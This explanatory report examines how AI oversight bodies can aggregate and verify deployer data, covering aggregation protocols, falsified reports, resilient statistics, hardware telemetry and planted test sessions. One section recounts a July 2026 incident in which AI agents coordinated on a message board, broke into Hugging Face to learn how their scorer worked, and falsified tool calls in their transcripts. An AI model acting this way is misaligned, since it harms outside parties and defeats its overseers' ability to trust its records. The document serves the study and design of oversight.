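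An aggregator could also invent sources, so the oversight body should keep its own register of deployers and issue their keys directly. It should also find out which deployers share an owner with an aggregator, and how much of the total comes from the others, because the confirmations can protect only that part. The rest needs checks on the sources themselves, since rearranging the tree will not help.

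The most useful independent source may be one with no stake in the result, such as a university that uses the same model. The university can confirm only the figure for its own sessions, so its confirmation shows that the aggregator handled that figure correctly but doesn't show that C told the truth.

### When the sources are AI deployers

Unlike sensors, AI companies compete with each other, and SHIA would show them each other's figures. To check the total in the example, A has to receive C's label, which contains the 89, and B's label, which contains the 5. B receives the subtotal for A and C. In a larger tree, most of the labels would contain subtotals for many companies, but each company would still see the figure of at least one close neighbour. Chan and colleagues deal only with the accuracy of totals and leave secrecy to other methods.

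Pedersen commitments, a different kind of commitment, could solve this. They let anyone combine the sealed figures for 10, 5 and 89 into a sealed figure for 104 without opening any of them. Each deployer would publish its sealed count and privately give the aggregator the information needed to open it. The aggregator would open only the total, and all the deployers could check it. As in Prio3, each deployer would also have to prove that its sealed count was within the permitted range. Nobody would have to confirm anything afterwards, so a deployer couldn't block the result once it had published its count. However, anyone who knew some of the counts could still subtract them from the exact total to learn about the rest.

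Companies should also replace SHIA's shared keys with digital signatures. The oversight body knows every shared key and could have produced any of the confirmation codes itself, so the codes would prove little in court. If the aggregator signed a receipt for B's "5 of 100" and later published a tree that left out that figure, B would have evidence that anyone could check and that its lawyers could use.

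For most AI oversight, sending the three signed rows to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality is probably still best. Sealed counts would be worth adding if the public gets only the total, because each deployer could check that the regulator had published it correctly. SHIA would be more useful with thousands of small deployers, especially if the regulator didn't want to keep a file on each one.

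Any noise added for privacy has to come after these checks. If the contractor added random noise to the 104 and reported 99, B couldn't tell whether the difference came from the noise or from the contractor dropping five of B's flags. The contractor should therefore pass on the exact total, and the oversight body should add the noise before it publishes. The deployers would still learn the exact total, because they need it for the check.

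## How can false or missing source data be detected?

An oversight body can detect false or missing source data by comparing a company's reports with evidence that the company doesn't control, such as a supplier's invoices or test sessions that the oversight body has planted. Calculations on the reports alone can expose careless mistakes but not a consistent lie. Well-chosen statistics also limit how much a false figure can change the result. All of these methods have gaps, and no AI regulator seems to use them together yet.

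### Why a report can't prove itself

Suppose B's filter flags five of its 100 sessions one week, but B reports 100 sessions and no flags. In another week, that same report could be true, so no calculation on the report alone can distinguish the false report from the true one. Requiring 100 full log entries doesn't solve the problem, because any entries B invented could have been true in another week. Signatures, commitments and validity proofs don't solve it either, since B can apply them to false entries as easily as to true ones.

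Chan and colleagues conclude that detecting false inputs requires some assumption about how the data should correlate. Two thermometers in the same room should roughly agree, so a reading of 90 degrees next to one of 20 is suspicious, but there is no similar reason to expect data from different deployers to agree.

Outside evidence can distinguish an accurate weekly report from a false one. If a company reports 100 conversations but the developer of its model billed it for 160, the company will struggle to explain the difference. A second report from the company would be much weaker evidence, because the company could make the two reports agree.

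### What comparisons have found in the EU

Even two reports from the same company often disagree. Online platforms send entries about their moderation decisions to the EU's Transparency Database and publish totals for the same decisions in separate transparency reports, which have had to follow a standard format since July 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the entries with the totals for the second half of 2025, using 630 million entries from eight platforms. The table gives some of their figures for decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own rules.

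| Platform | Entries in the database | Total in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

Snapchat reported 2,961 decisions that began with someone's notice of illegal content, but had 1,755,538 entries for such decisions in the database. X reported 388,095 such decisions and had no matching entries.

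Gaps this large in public data look more like confusion than deception. Snapchat's two systems probably sort the same decisions into different categories, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the database has only about 2.4 million Snapchat entries of any kind and the report lists almost 20 million decisions. Late entries can also look like missing ones. X sent nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 31 days.

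*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found similar problems in Instagram's earlier figures for terminated accounts. Instagram's second transparency report listed 15.4 million terminations, compared with 9.0 million in the database, and its third listed 18.0 million, compared with 12.6 million. In the fourth period the database figure was higher, at 23.7 million compared with 18.5 million in the report. Because the gap changes direction, a regulator can't correct for it. The mismatch may be partly due to terminology, since Instagram's reports count "account terminations" and its database entries record "account restrictions".

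Sekwenz and colleagues recommend checking whether the subtotals in a report add up, whether different reports agree, and whether figures change over time without explanation. Instagram's total removals, for example, fell from 37.0 million to 12.1 million between its second and third reports. Nearly all of the fall was in spam, and the reports don't explain it.

Some errors can be detected without a second report to compare. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) describes entries from four platforms that dated a moderation decision before the publication of the content it concerned. Software could reject such entries on arrival. Comparison with public statistics can also reveal implausible figures. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues calculate that this is 1.65 times the number of residents, businesses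 and foreign tourists combined. In its report, Google attributes possible overcounting to the difficulty of following one person across devices, although the figures cover people who had signed in.

Publishing the data has not been enough to fix it. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found widespread inconsistencies in the first 100 days of entries, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that many persist. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same contradiction in late 2025.

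An AI regulator that compared reports in this way should expect many alarms from honest companies, especially in the first few years. It should also not treat agreement between reports as proof that they are accurate and complete. Facebook's two figures differ by only 7%, which suggests its systems are consistent, but both could omit the same decisions.

### Digit tests

Auditors sometimes look for invented figures by examining their first digits. In many collections of numbers that range over several powers of ten, such as the populations of towns, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit d as

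log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly than Benford's law predicts, so a set of figures that departs from the law may deserve a closer look.

However, many genuine figures don't follow the law. If C runs between 8,000 and 9,999 sessions every week, all its weekly totals begin with an 8 or a 9, and C fails the test. Even for figures that do follow the law, a test with the usual 5% threshold would wrongly flag about 15 of 300 honest companies each time. Fifty-two weekly totals are too few to reveal anything but crude invention, while with millions of figures the test flags trivial departures from the law. The test is also badly suited to detecting missing sessions, because a count from an incomplete log is still a real count and may look normal. A regulator could use digit tests to decide whom to audit first, but should never treat a failed test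 by itself as evidence of fraud.

### How far false values can move a statistic

If an oversight body can't identify the false values, it can choose statistics that they don't affect much. Wagner (2004), in *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks*, gives the example of an office worker who wants more air conditioning. The building responds to the average temperature of its rooms, so she holds a cigarette lighter under one sensor to raise it. Encryption or a better protocol wouldn't prevent this, because a single extreme reading can shift an average.

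Wagner treats a statistic f as an estimate of some true quantity. Let rms(f) be its root-mean-square error, roughly the typical size of its error, when every source is honest. Let rms*(f, k) be the same error after an attacker has replaced k of the n values in the most damaging way. The statistic is (k, α)-resilient if

rms*(f, k) ≤ α × rms(f).

An α near 1 means that k false values hardly affect the result, so a smaller α is safer. Chan and colleagues' survey mistakenly states the reverse. Wagner also uses the breakdown point, the share of false values at which an attacker can shift the result by any amount.

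| Statistic | α with k false values | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, average or maximum | Unlimited, even for one false value | 0 |
| Average with every value limited to the range l to u | About 1 + (u − l)k / (σ√n) | Not applicable |
| Average without the highest and lowest 5% | Limited below the breakdown point | 5% |
| Median | Limited below the breakdown point | 50% |
| Count | At most 1 + k / √(nθ(1 − θ)) | Not applicable |

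Here σ is the standard deviation of the honest values, and θ is the probability that a source contributes a 1 to the count. The breakdown point doesn't apply to a count or a limited average because both always stay within a fixed range.

Wagner also gives formulas for α for the median and the trimmed average (which leaves out the extremes), but they seem to contain an error. In his appendix, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrinks as the number of sensors grows, whereas for values that follow a bell curve it stays at about 3.3 standard deviations. The breakdown points don't depend on this step, and each false value still moves the median by at most one place in the sorted list.

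For the flags in the running example, n is 10,000 and θ is 1.04%, so the square root in the last row is about 10, which is how much a count of 104 would vary by chance from week to week. If B hides its five flags, α is at most 1.5, and the change is smaller than this chance variation. If C hides all 89 of its flags, α is at most 9.8. A count is resilient only in the sense that each false value changes it by one, so a few false values can still change a small count by a large proportion.

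Limiting the range of accepted values makes an average less vulnerable to false data, but the limit is hard to choose. If session lengths can be up to a day, α for 100 false values from B is about 420. A one-hour limit reduces it to about 18, but the average then counts an all-night session the same as an hour-long one.

The most important condition for AI oversight is that k counts values, not companies. Wagner hoped for "safety in numbers", with thousands of sensors and only a few controlled by an attacker. But C alone supplies 89% of the sessions, well above the median's breakdown point, so it could shift the median session length to almost any value. Medians protect a total against false data from small deployers much better than from large ones.

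A statistic that resists false values can also hide a rare disaster, because it discounts extreme values whether they are false or real. In the earlier histogram, 64 of the 10,000 sessions lasted 20 minutes or more. If each of them had run for 24 hours, the average would have risen from 5 minutes to about 14, but the median and the trimmed average would not have changed. Wagner warns against using resilient statistics to find a "needle in the haystack" and gives the example of a fire alarm, which has to respond to the first sensor that detects smoke. An oversight body should therefore collect a count of extreme sessions alongside any median, and investigate each report of an extreme instead of discarding it.

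### Noise that gives false reports more weight

The privacy method also affects how much damage a false report can do. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that when every source adds noise to its own data, dishonest sources have more influence than they would without that noise.

Randomised response shows why. The honest signal is weak, so the aggregator's correction has to magnify it. With ε at 1, the correction divides by 0.462, the difference between the 73.1% chance of a true answer and the 26.9% chance of a false one. This also magnifies the false reports. If a source lies about its flag but adds the noise correctly, it raises the estimated total by one on average. If it skips the noise and always reports a flag, it raises the total by

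0.731 / 0.462 ≈ 1.6.

Stronger privacy lets dishonest sources distort the estimate more. With ε at 0.1, each one can add 10.5 flags, so 100 dishonest sources among the 10,000 could raise the estimate from 104 flags to about 1,155. They could also lower it.

Cheu and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every local method in which each source sends its data without further exchanges, not just randomised response. For yes-or-no data, the influence of false reports grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε when ε is small. For data with d categories, the factor can reach about √d / ε. With 100 categories and ε at 1, sources that make up 1% of the total could distort the distribution by about 10% instead of 1%, ignoring constants. Some popular methods are much more vulnerable than the best ones, even when they are equally accurate with honest sources.

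Cheu and colleagues suggest addressing this with attestation, to ensure that noise is added correctly, or with cryptographic methods that are as accurate as having a single trusted party add the noise. The two-server arrangement with validity proofs is also a good choice because it limits each session to 0 or 1 before anyone adds noise, so a false report can change the total by only one.

### Evidence from outside the report

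| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Later changes and deletions | Sessions that nobody recorded |
| Attested recorder | A modified logging program | Sessions on servers without the recorder |
| Invoices and other parties' counts | A large shortfall in reported use | False safety flags |
| Hardware telemetry | Undeclared training of models | Individual missing sessions |
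| Audit of original records | Wrong labels and invented sessions | Sessions missing from the records |
| Planted test sessions | Omitted sessions | Omissions that spare the test sessions |

### Logs that reveal later changes

A company can add records to an append-only log but can't change or remove old ones without leaving a trace. Each record gets the next number in a sequence and contains a hash of the previous record, so if someone changed record 40, its hash would no longer match the one in record 41. The company might send its newest number and hash to the oversight body every hour. If an auditor later asks for the week's 100 records, a missing number or a wrong hash will show that someone has tampered with the log. The technique works on a large scale, since web browsers rely on public append-only logs to expose wrongly issued website security certificates.

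B could still rewrite anything it had recorded since it last sent a hash, which is a reason to require hashes hourly rather than weekly. Privacy law may require B to delete a conversation. If the record contains only a hash of the text, B can delete the text and leave the sequence intact.

The oversight body can't use the log to detect a session that B never recorded or an entry that B falsified from the start. An attested recorder narrows this gap by running the logging program in protected hardware and signing each record as the session happens, so B can't remove flagged sessions before the count. The recorder should be placed where every session has to pass, such as the gateway that forwards requests to the model. The oversight body also needs a complete list of B's gateways, because attestation doesn't cover servers without the recorder.

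### Counts that other parties keep

B's suppliers and customers keep their own records of the same sessions. The developer charges B for tokens, the cloud host charges for computing time, and a business customer may count its own use. Their interests differ from B's. B might want to report fewer sessions, but a developer that left half of B's tokens off the invoice would lose half its income from B.

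An invoice can reveal proportionally smaller omissions at larger companies. If sessions use 20,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000, C's 8,900 sessions should use about 178 million tokens, give or take 1%, so an omission of 5% would stand out. For B's 100 sessions the margin is 10%, so a 5% omission would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The comparison also assumes that somebody other than the deployer has measured the average.

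Invoices don't show which sessions were flagged. They also don't exist when a company runs its own model on its own computers, as the largest developers often do. For those companies, the oversight body has to look for physical evidence or run its own tests.

### What the hardware can reveal

The chips that run AI models give off physical evidence of how they are being used. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that tries to detect when a graphics processor is training a model, as opposed to running a finished model or doing other work. The program takes nine measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, without reading the model or its data. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much energy as running a finished model, and a developer can't update the model without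 using that extra energy.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA processor and used a program to distinguish training from other work. It classified 98.2% of half-minute periods correctly, recognising 98.9% of the training and mistaking 3.1% of the other work for training. They then disguised training in 20 broad ways and tested the program on disguises it had not learned from. It was right 95.2% of the time on average when the evader had no access to the program. When the evader had studied how the program worked, detection fell to between 43% and 87%.

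At an error rate of 3.1%, a processor that never trained anything would be falsely flagged in about 88 half-minute periods a day, so a regulator should respond only to a sustained signal. The results depend on readings that the owner can't alter, which would require additional protection in the chip or its built-in software. None of the tests used more than eight processors in one machine, far fewer than a large developer uses.

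In 49 of the runs, Rahman and Tajdari also measured the whole computer's electricity use with a smart plug. The plug broadly confirmed the processor's own power readings and also detected extra work elsewhere in the computer that those readings didn't include. A meter on a data centre's supply could provide a similar check that the operator's software couldn't alter.

This kind of telemetry could help a regulator check a developer's claim that it isn't training a large model at a particular site. It would be almost useless for finding B's five flagged sessions. At most, it could show that a data centre was far busier than expected from its session counts.

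### Audits of the original records

An auditor can compare the entries in a report with the original conversations and rerun the safety filter on them, provided the company has kept both the text and the old version of the filter. If the auditor starts from B's list of sessions and looks up the originals, the check can find wrong labels and invented sessions, but it cannot find sessions missing from the list, even if the auditor checks every line.

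To find sessions missing from B's log, the auditor needs a list that B did not make. The auditor could pick response IDs at random from the developer's records and ask B for the sessions they belong to. This is more precise than comparing invoices, and it also works for small deployers. B should commit to its log before it learns which responses the auditor picked.

### Planted test sessions

An oversight body can also create its own list of sessions by using the system as an ordinary customer would. It records these test sessions, waits until the company has committed to its log, and then asks for the matching entries. If the company omits sessions at random, the spot-check formula gives the chance that at least one test session is missing from the log.

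| Share of sessions omitted | Test sessions needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |

The number of planted sessions doesn't depend on the company's size. Sixty would go unnoticed among C's 8,900 sessions but would stand out when added to B's 100, so at B the tester should spread them over several months. The oversight body also has to subtract its own sessions from the totals. Unlike in other audits, the tester can ask for the complete record of a planted session without invading anyone's privacy.

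The formula assumes that omissions are random, but a company hiding problems would be more likely to leave out flagged sessions. If the tester planted only harmless requests, all of them would appear in the log. Some test sessions should therefore contain material that the filter ought to flag but that would do no harm if the system complied. A missing flag is weaker evidence than a missing session, because filters make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. If the filter normally catches 90% of such material, it would miss about two of 20 test sessions containing it. The chance of it missing ten or more by mistake is below 1 in 100,000.

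Planted sessions fail if the company can recognise them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and reduced emissions only then. A company that recognised the regulator's accounts could record those sessions faithfully and omit others, and the 95% in the table would be meaningless. The planted sessions should resemble ordinary use in their accounts, timing and tasks, and people who don't work for the company should design them.

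## When are summaries not enough?

Summaries can show an oversight body that something is wrong, sometimes before any single company could notice. But they rarely show what happened or why, and a total can hide a serious problem at one site. After AI agents attacked another company in July 2026, outside investigators needed the agents' records to explain the attack. An oversight body can ask for such detail in stages, but in trials so far the companies have kept the right to refuse.

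### What a total reveals and hides

Suppose that ten deployers each expect one incident a month, and one month each has three. If incidents are independent, a deployer that expects one will have three or more about 8% of the time, so none of the ten has much reason to worry. Someone has to add up the counts to see how unusual this is. The total is 30 where the aggregator expected 10, and chance alone would produce a total that high about 2.5 times in 10 million.

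The conclusion depends heavily on the expected number of incidents. If the correct figure is two per site, the expected total is 20, and a total of 30 or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The incidents may also share a harmless cause. If all ten deployers bought their filter from one supplier, a stricter version could triple every count without any change in the AI systems' behavior.

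Adding up counts from many sites can also hide a problem at one of them. Suppose the expected number of incidents is one at each of 1,000 sites, and one site has 12. The chance of that at an ordinary site is below 1 in a billion. If the other 999 sites have 999 incidents between them, the total is 1,011, and a total at least that high would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

Sending the maximum along with the sum solves this. Among 1,000 ordinary sites, the highest count is usually five or six, and it reaches eight in only about 1% of months, so a maximum of 12 stands out. A rule that suppresses small groups could remove the signal again if it dropped the site before anyone calculated the maximum.

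The highest count is less useful when sites differ in size. Among deployers A, B and C, the highest count is C's 89 flags, although B is the unusual one. The highest rate can instead single out a very small site, since one session with one flag gives a rate of 100%. A better figure is the probability that a site with the normal flag rate would get at least the reported count. If the normal rate is 1%, this probability is about 0.3% for B and more than 50% for A and C. The aggregator can report the smallest probability along with the number of sites, because the smallest of 1,000 will often be around 1 in 1,000 by chance.

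Neither the sum nor the maximum would reveal a moderate problem in one industry. If 20 of the 1,000 sites are hospitals with four incidents each, the total is about 1,060 and the hospitals' highest count is only four. A subtotal for hospitals would be 80 where the aggregator expected 20, which is far too many to be chance. To calculate that subtotal, the aggregator must have kept a record of each site's industry.

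### When every group improves and the total gets worse

Simpson's paradox, which appeared earlier when B's share of sessions grew, can also occur inside one company that has two kinds of use.

| | Flagged sessions, first quarter | Flagged sessions, second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 48 of 6,000 (0.8%) |
| Agent runs | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) |
| All | 140 of 10,000 (1.4%) | 208 of 10,000 (2.08%) |

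Both kinds of use became safer, but agent runs, which are riskier, grew from 10% to 40% of all sessions. To separate the two effects, an aggregator can apply the new rates to the old mix of sessions. That gives 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.12%, so the overall rate would have fallen if the mix had stayed the same. A regulator concerned with total harm should still care about the rise to 2.08%.

The reverse pattern would be more dangerous for an overseer. If the second-quarter figures in the table had come first, the pooled rate would have dropped by a third even though chats and agent runs had both become riskier.

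A constant total can also hide a change in severity. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a training run for the model mainly responsible. During the run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Counting the serious cases separately would have shown this, but OpenAI had not been tracking the behaviour and measured both rates only after the incident, by searching old transcripts.

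### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but many began leaving each other messages on an internal server. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

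A weekly count of flagged sessions would probably have missed all of this. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual filters for dangerous cyber activity, so those filters could not flag anything. The sessions were also internal tests, which a report on customers' use would leave out. Other counts could have shown more, but not everything the investigators learned.

| Finding | Could a count have shown it? |
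|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack | Yes, with counters for messages between agents and for contact with Hugging Face |
| Messages peaked on 11 July | Yes, with daily counts |
| One agent gave out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active | Only after someone had read the messages and sorted them |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | No |
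| About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls | Only after someone had discovered the technique |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack | No |

The evidence of motive was in the agents' written reasoning. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find clues about the scorer. Their false belief drove much of their work, and nobody could have learned of it from a tally of their actions.

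Even with the transcripts, the two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas METR thinks learning how to trick the scorer mattered more. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that wanted information about the scorer.

Counts did help explain the cause once OpenAI knew what to compare. None of its models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks pushed agents towards the board, but nobody could calculate this ratio until somebody had discovered the board.

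Individual records showed that OpenAI and Hugging Face were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its side, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was behind them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials in files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Before that match, an oversight body with one incident report from each company would have counted two incidents.

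The order of events was hard to establish even from full transcripts, which had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Weekly totals would have omitted the order entirely, including the fact that most agents joined the attack only after a few had shown it could work.

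Falsified tool calls are an example of a harm that nobody had a category for. Some agents made their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it in small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, but an oversight body would want to know whether they do, because the system under observation, rather than the company, was altering the evidence.

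### Detailed records have limits too

OpenAI had the logs throughout and still missed the warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to agents that were using the server as a message board, but the staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed the server, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and fixed the weakness, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Incident response leaders did not yet realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI did not recognise the connection between its agents and Hugging Face until an alert on 19 July.

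OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection could show how the attack worked but not how typical it was. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board.

To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This check resembles comparing B's log with the developer's response IDs. But many transcripts were still missing short stretches, and OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

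The investigators could not read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and its summaries often reflected the viewpoint of the agent they described. In one case, a summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Although the investigators also relied on summaries, they could open a transcript when a summary looked wrong, which someone given only a total can't do.

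OpenAI also set limits on the work. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions. These excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its text notes otherwise. It also admits that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions, which is a good reason for a regulator not to depend on invitations.

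### Triggers for more detail

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges a company to provide more than its usual summary. The company might first have to break a total down by model and day, then supply some records, and finally admit investigators.

The threshold determines how many blameless companies have to respond. Suppose again that 1,000 sites each expect one incident a month. If three incidents were enough to trigger a request, chance alone would trigger about 80 requests a month. A threshold of seven would reduce that to about one a year, but a site whose true rate had tripled would reach it in only about 3% of months. A threshold on the total over several months would catch that site more reliably, but it would take longer.

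A company that knows the threshold can also report six to stay below it. An oversight body should therefore check some randomly chosen sites each month, whatever they report. It should also act on evidence from outsiders, such as Hugging Face's public statement on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in.

Some events are serious enough that a single one should require a company to call in outsiders. If the rule had covered any AI agent that gained administrator access without permission, OpenAI would have had to call them in on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The outsiders might have understood the message board sooner than OpenAI did, but this is far from certain, because OpenAI's own staff had already seen it.

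METR favours investigating in steps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a narrow inquiry to establish basic facts, such as which models and safeguards were involved, followed by a fuller one to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The fuller inquiry could take weeks or months. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that the law should require investigations of incidents above a set level of severity. Without such a requirement, companies with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to the fuller inquiry.

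### Samples of records

Random samples of transcripts might have exposed the message board early. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, about 2.4% of them used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one of theirs. A reader would still have had to notice the messages in a very long transcript. A sample of the same size from the first few hours, when only about 50 agents were on the board, would probably have included none from agents using it.

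Sampling works better if it favours unusual sessions without ignoring ordinary ones. An auditor at B could read all five flagged sessions and a random 20 of the other 95. To estimate a rate for all 100 sessions, the auditor would count each of those 20 as 4.75 sessions (95 / 20).

When a session refers to another agent or user, the auditor should also be able to request the related records, because agents that each do one harmless-looking part of a harmful job may seem innocent when their sessions are sampled separately. The auditor should have to give a reason for each request, since it exposes someone outside the random sample.

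### Questions sent to the data

An oversight body can also get new answers without receiving any records, by sending a program to the company that holds them. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, open-source software for doing this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how an outside researcher proposes a question, the company approves it, and the researcher receives the answer but no other information about the company's systems.

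In 2023, OpenMined tried this with Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion stored each video's ID, title and tags on a secure server, along with how strongly its algorithm had recommended the video. The researchers wrote and tested a program using made-up data in the same format, then submitted it with an explanation of how it would test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the program to run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

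The finding depends on Dailymotion having uploaded complete and accurate data, which the researchers could not inspect. Beers and Toner say future versions might prevent a company from manipulating an audit by deleting logs. Until then, an oversight body should make the company commit to its records before the company learns the audit question.

In a related pilot, researchers sent LinkedIn queries about roughly 70 million rows of data, each describing the post at the top of one user's feed in one session. OpenDP, the project whose software added noise to the answers, says LinkedIn required differential privacy and set a privacy budget for each query. This approach suits a study of millions of sessions much better than an investigation, which may need so many questions about the same few people that the noise would obscure the answers. Researchers quoted in Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford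 experts call for greater access to platform data* also warn that privacy methods can distort findings and increase disparities for racial minorities.

The main attraction of queries for AI oversight is that a regulator can ask about something nobody thought of when the company compiled its summaries. If a regulator learned in May about a new kind of fraud, it could send A, B and C a program to search for it in their records since January. But the regulator needs to know what to look for. At OpenAI, a simple text search for the name of the message board found most of the relevant transcripts. An outsider could have sent that search as a query, but only after someone had read enough transcripts to learn the name.

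### OpenMined's trial with a stand-in model

Sometimes the oversight body has secrets of its own, such as test questions about biological weapons. In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, to test a way to protect both sides' secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied questions, and a program ran them together in protected hardware. Both sides had to approve the program first, and attestation showed that the hardware ran only what they had approved.

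The test used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. With everyone on a call, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 71 seconds of computing. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, but not that either would trust the system with a real secret or that the system could handle a large model.

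OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed its central goal because the assets were public. In 2026, two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used the software to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. This is progress, but it concerns how a model answers test questions. Dailymotion's simpler arrangement is closer to what an oversight body would need to examine how people and agents use a system.

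### The right to refuse

In all the deployments that Beers and Toner discuss, the company could approve or deny every question. This is reasonable for voluntary research, and a review can catch a program that would leak users' data. But it is a serious weakness for oversight, because a company could refuse a question that would expose a problem. Beers and Toner propose legislation as a backstop, such as an American bill that would require social media companies to provide data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

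A regulator with the legal power to demand records could use the same software on different terms. The company might have a week to object that a program would reveal personal data or a trade secret, and would have to suggest a version that answered the question without revealing either. If the two sides could not agree, the regulator or a court would decide. The regulator could also publish how many questions each company had challenged, but not the questions themselves, so that people could see if a company habitually refused.
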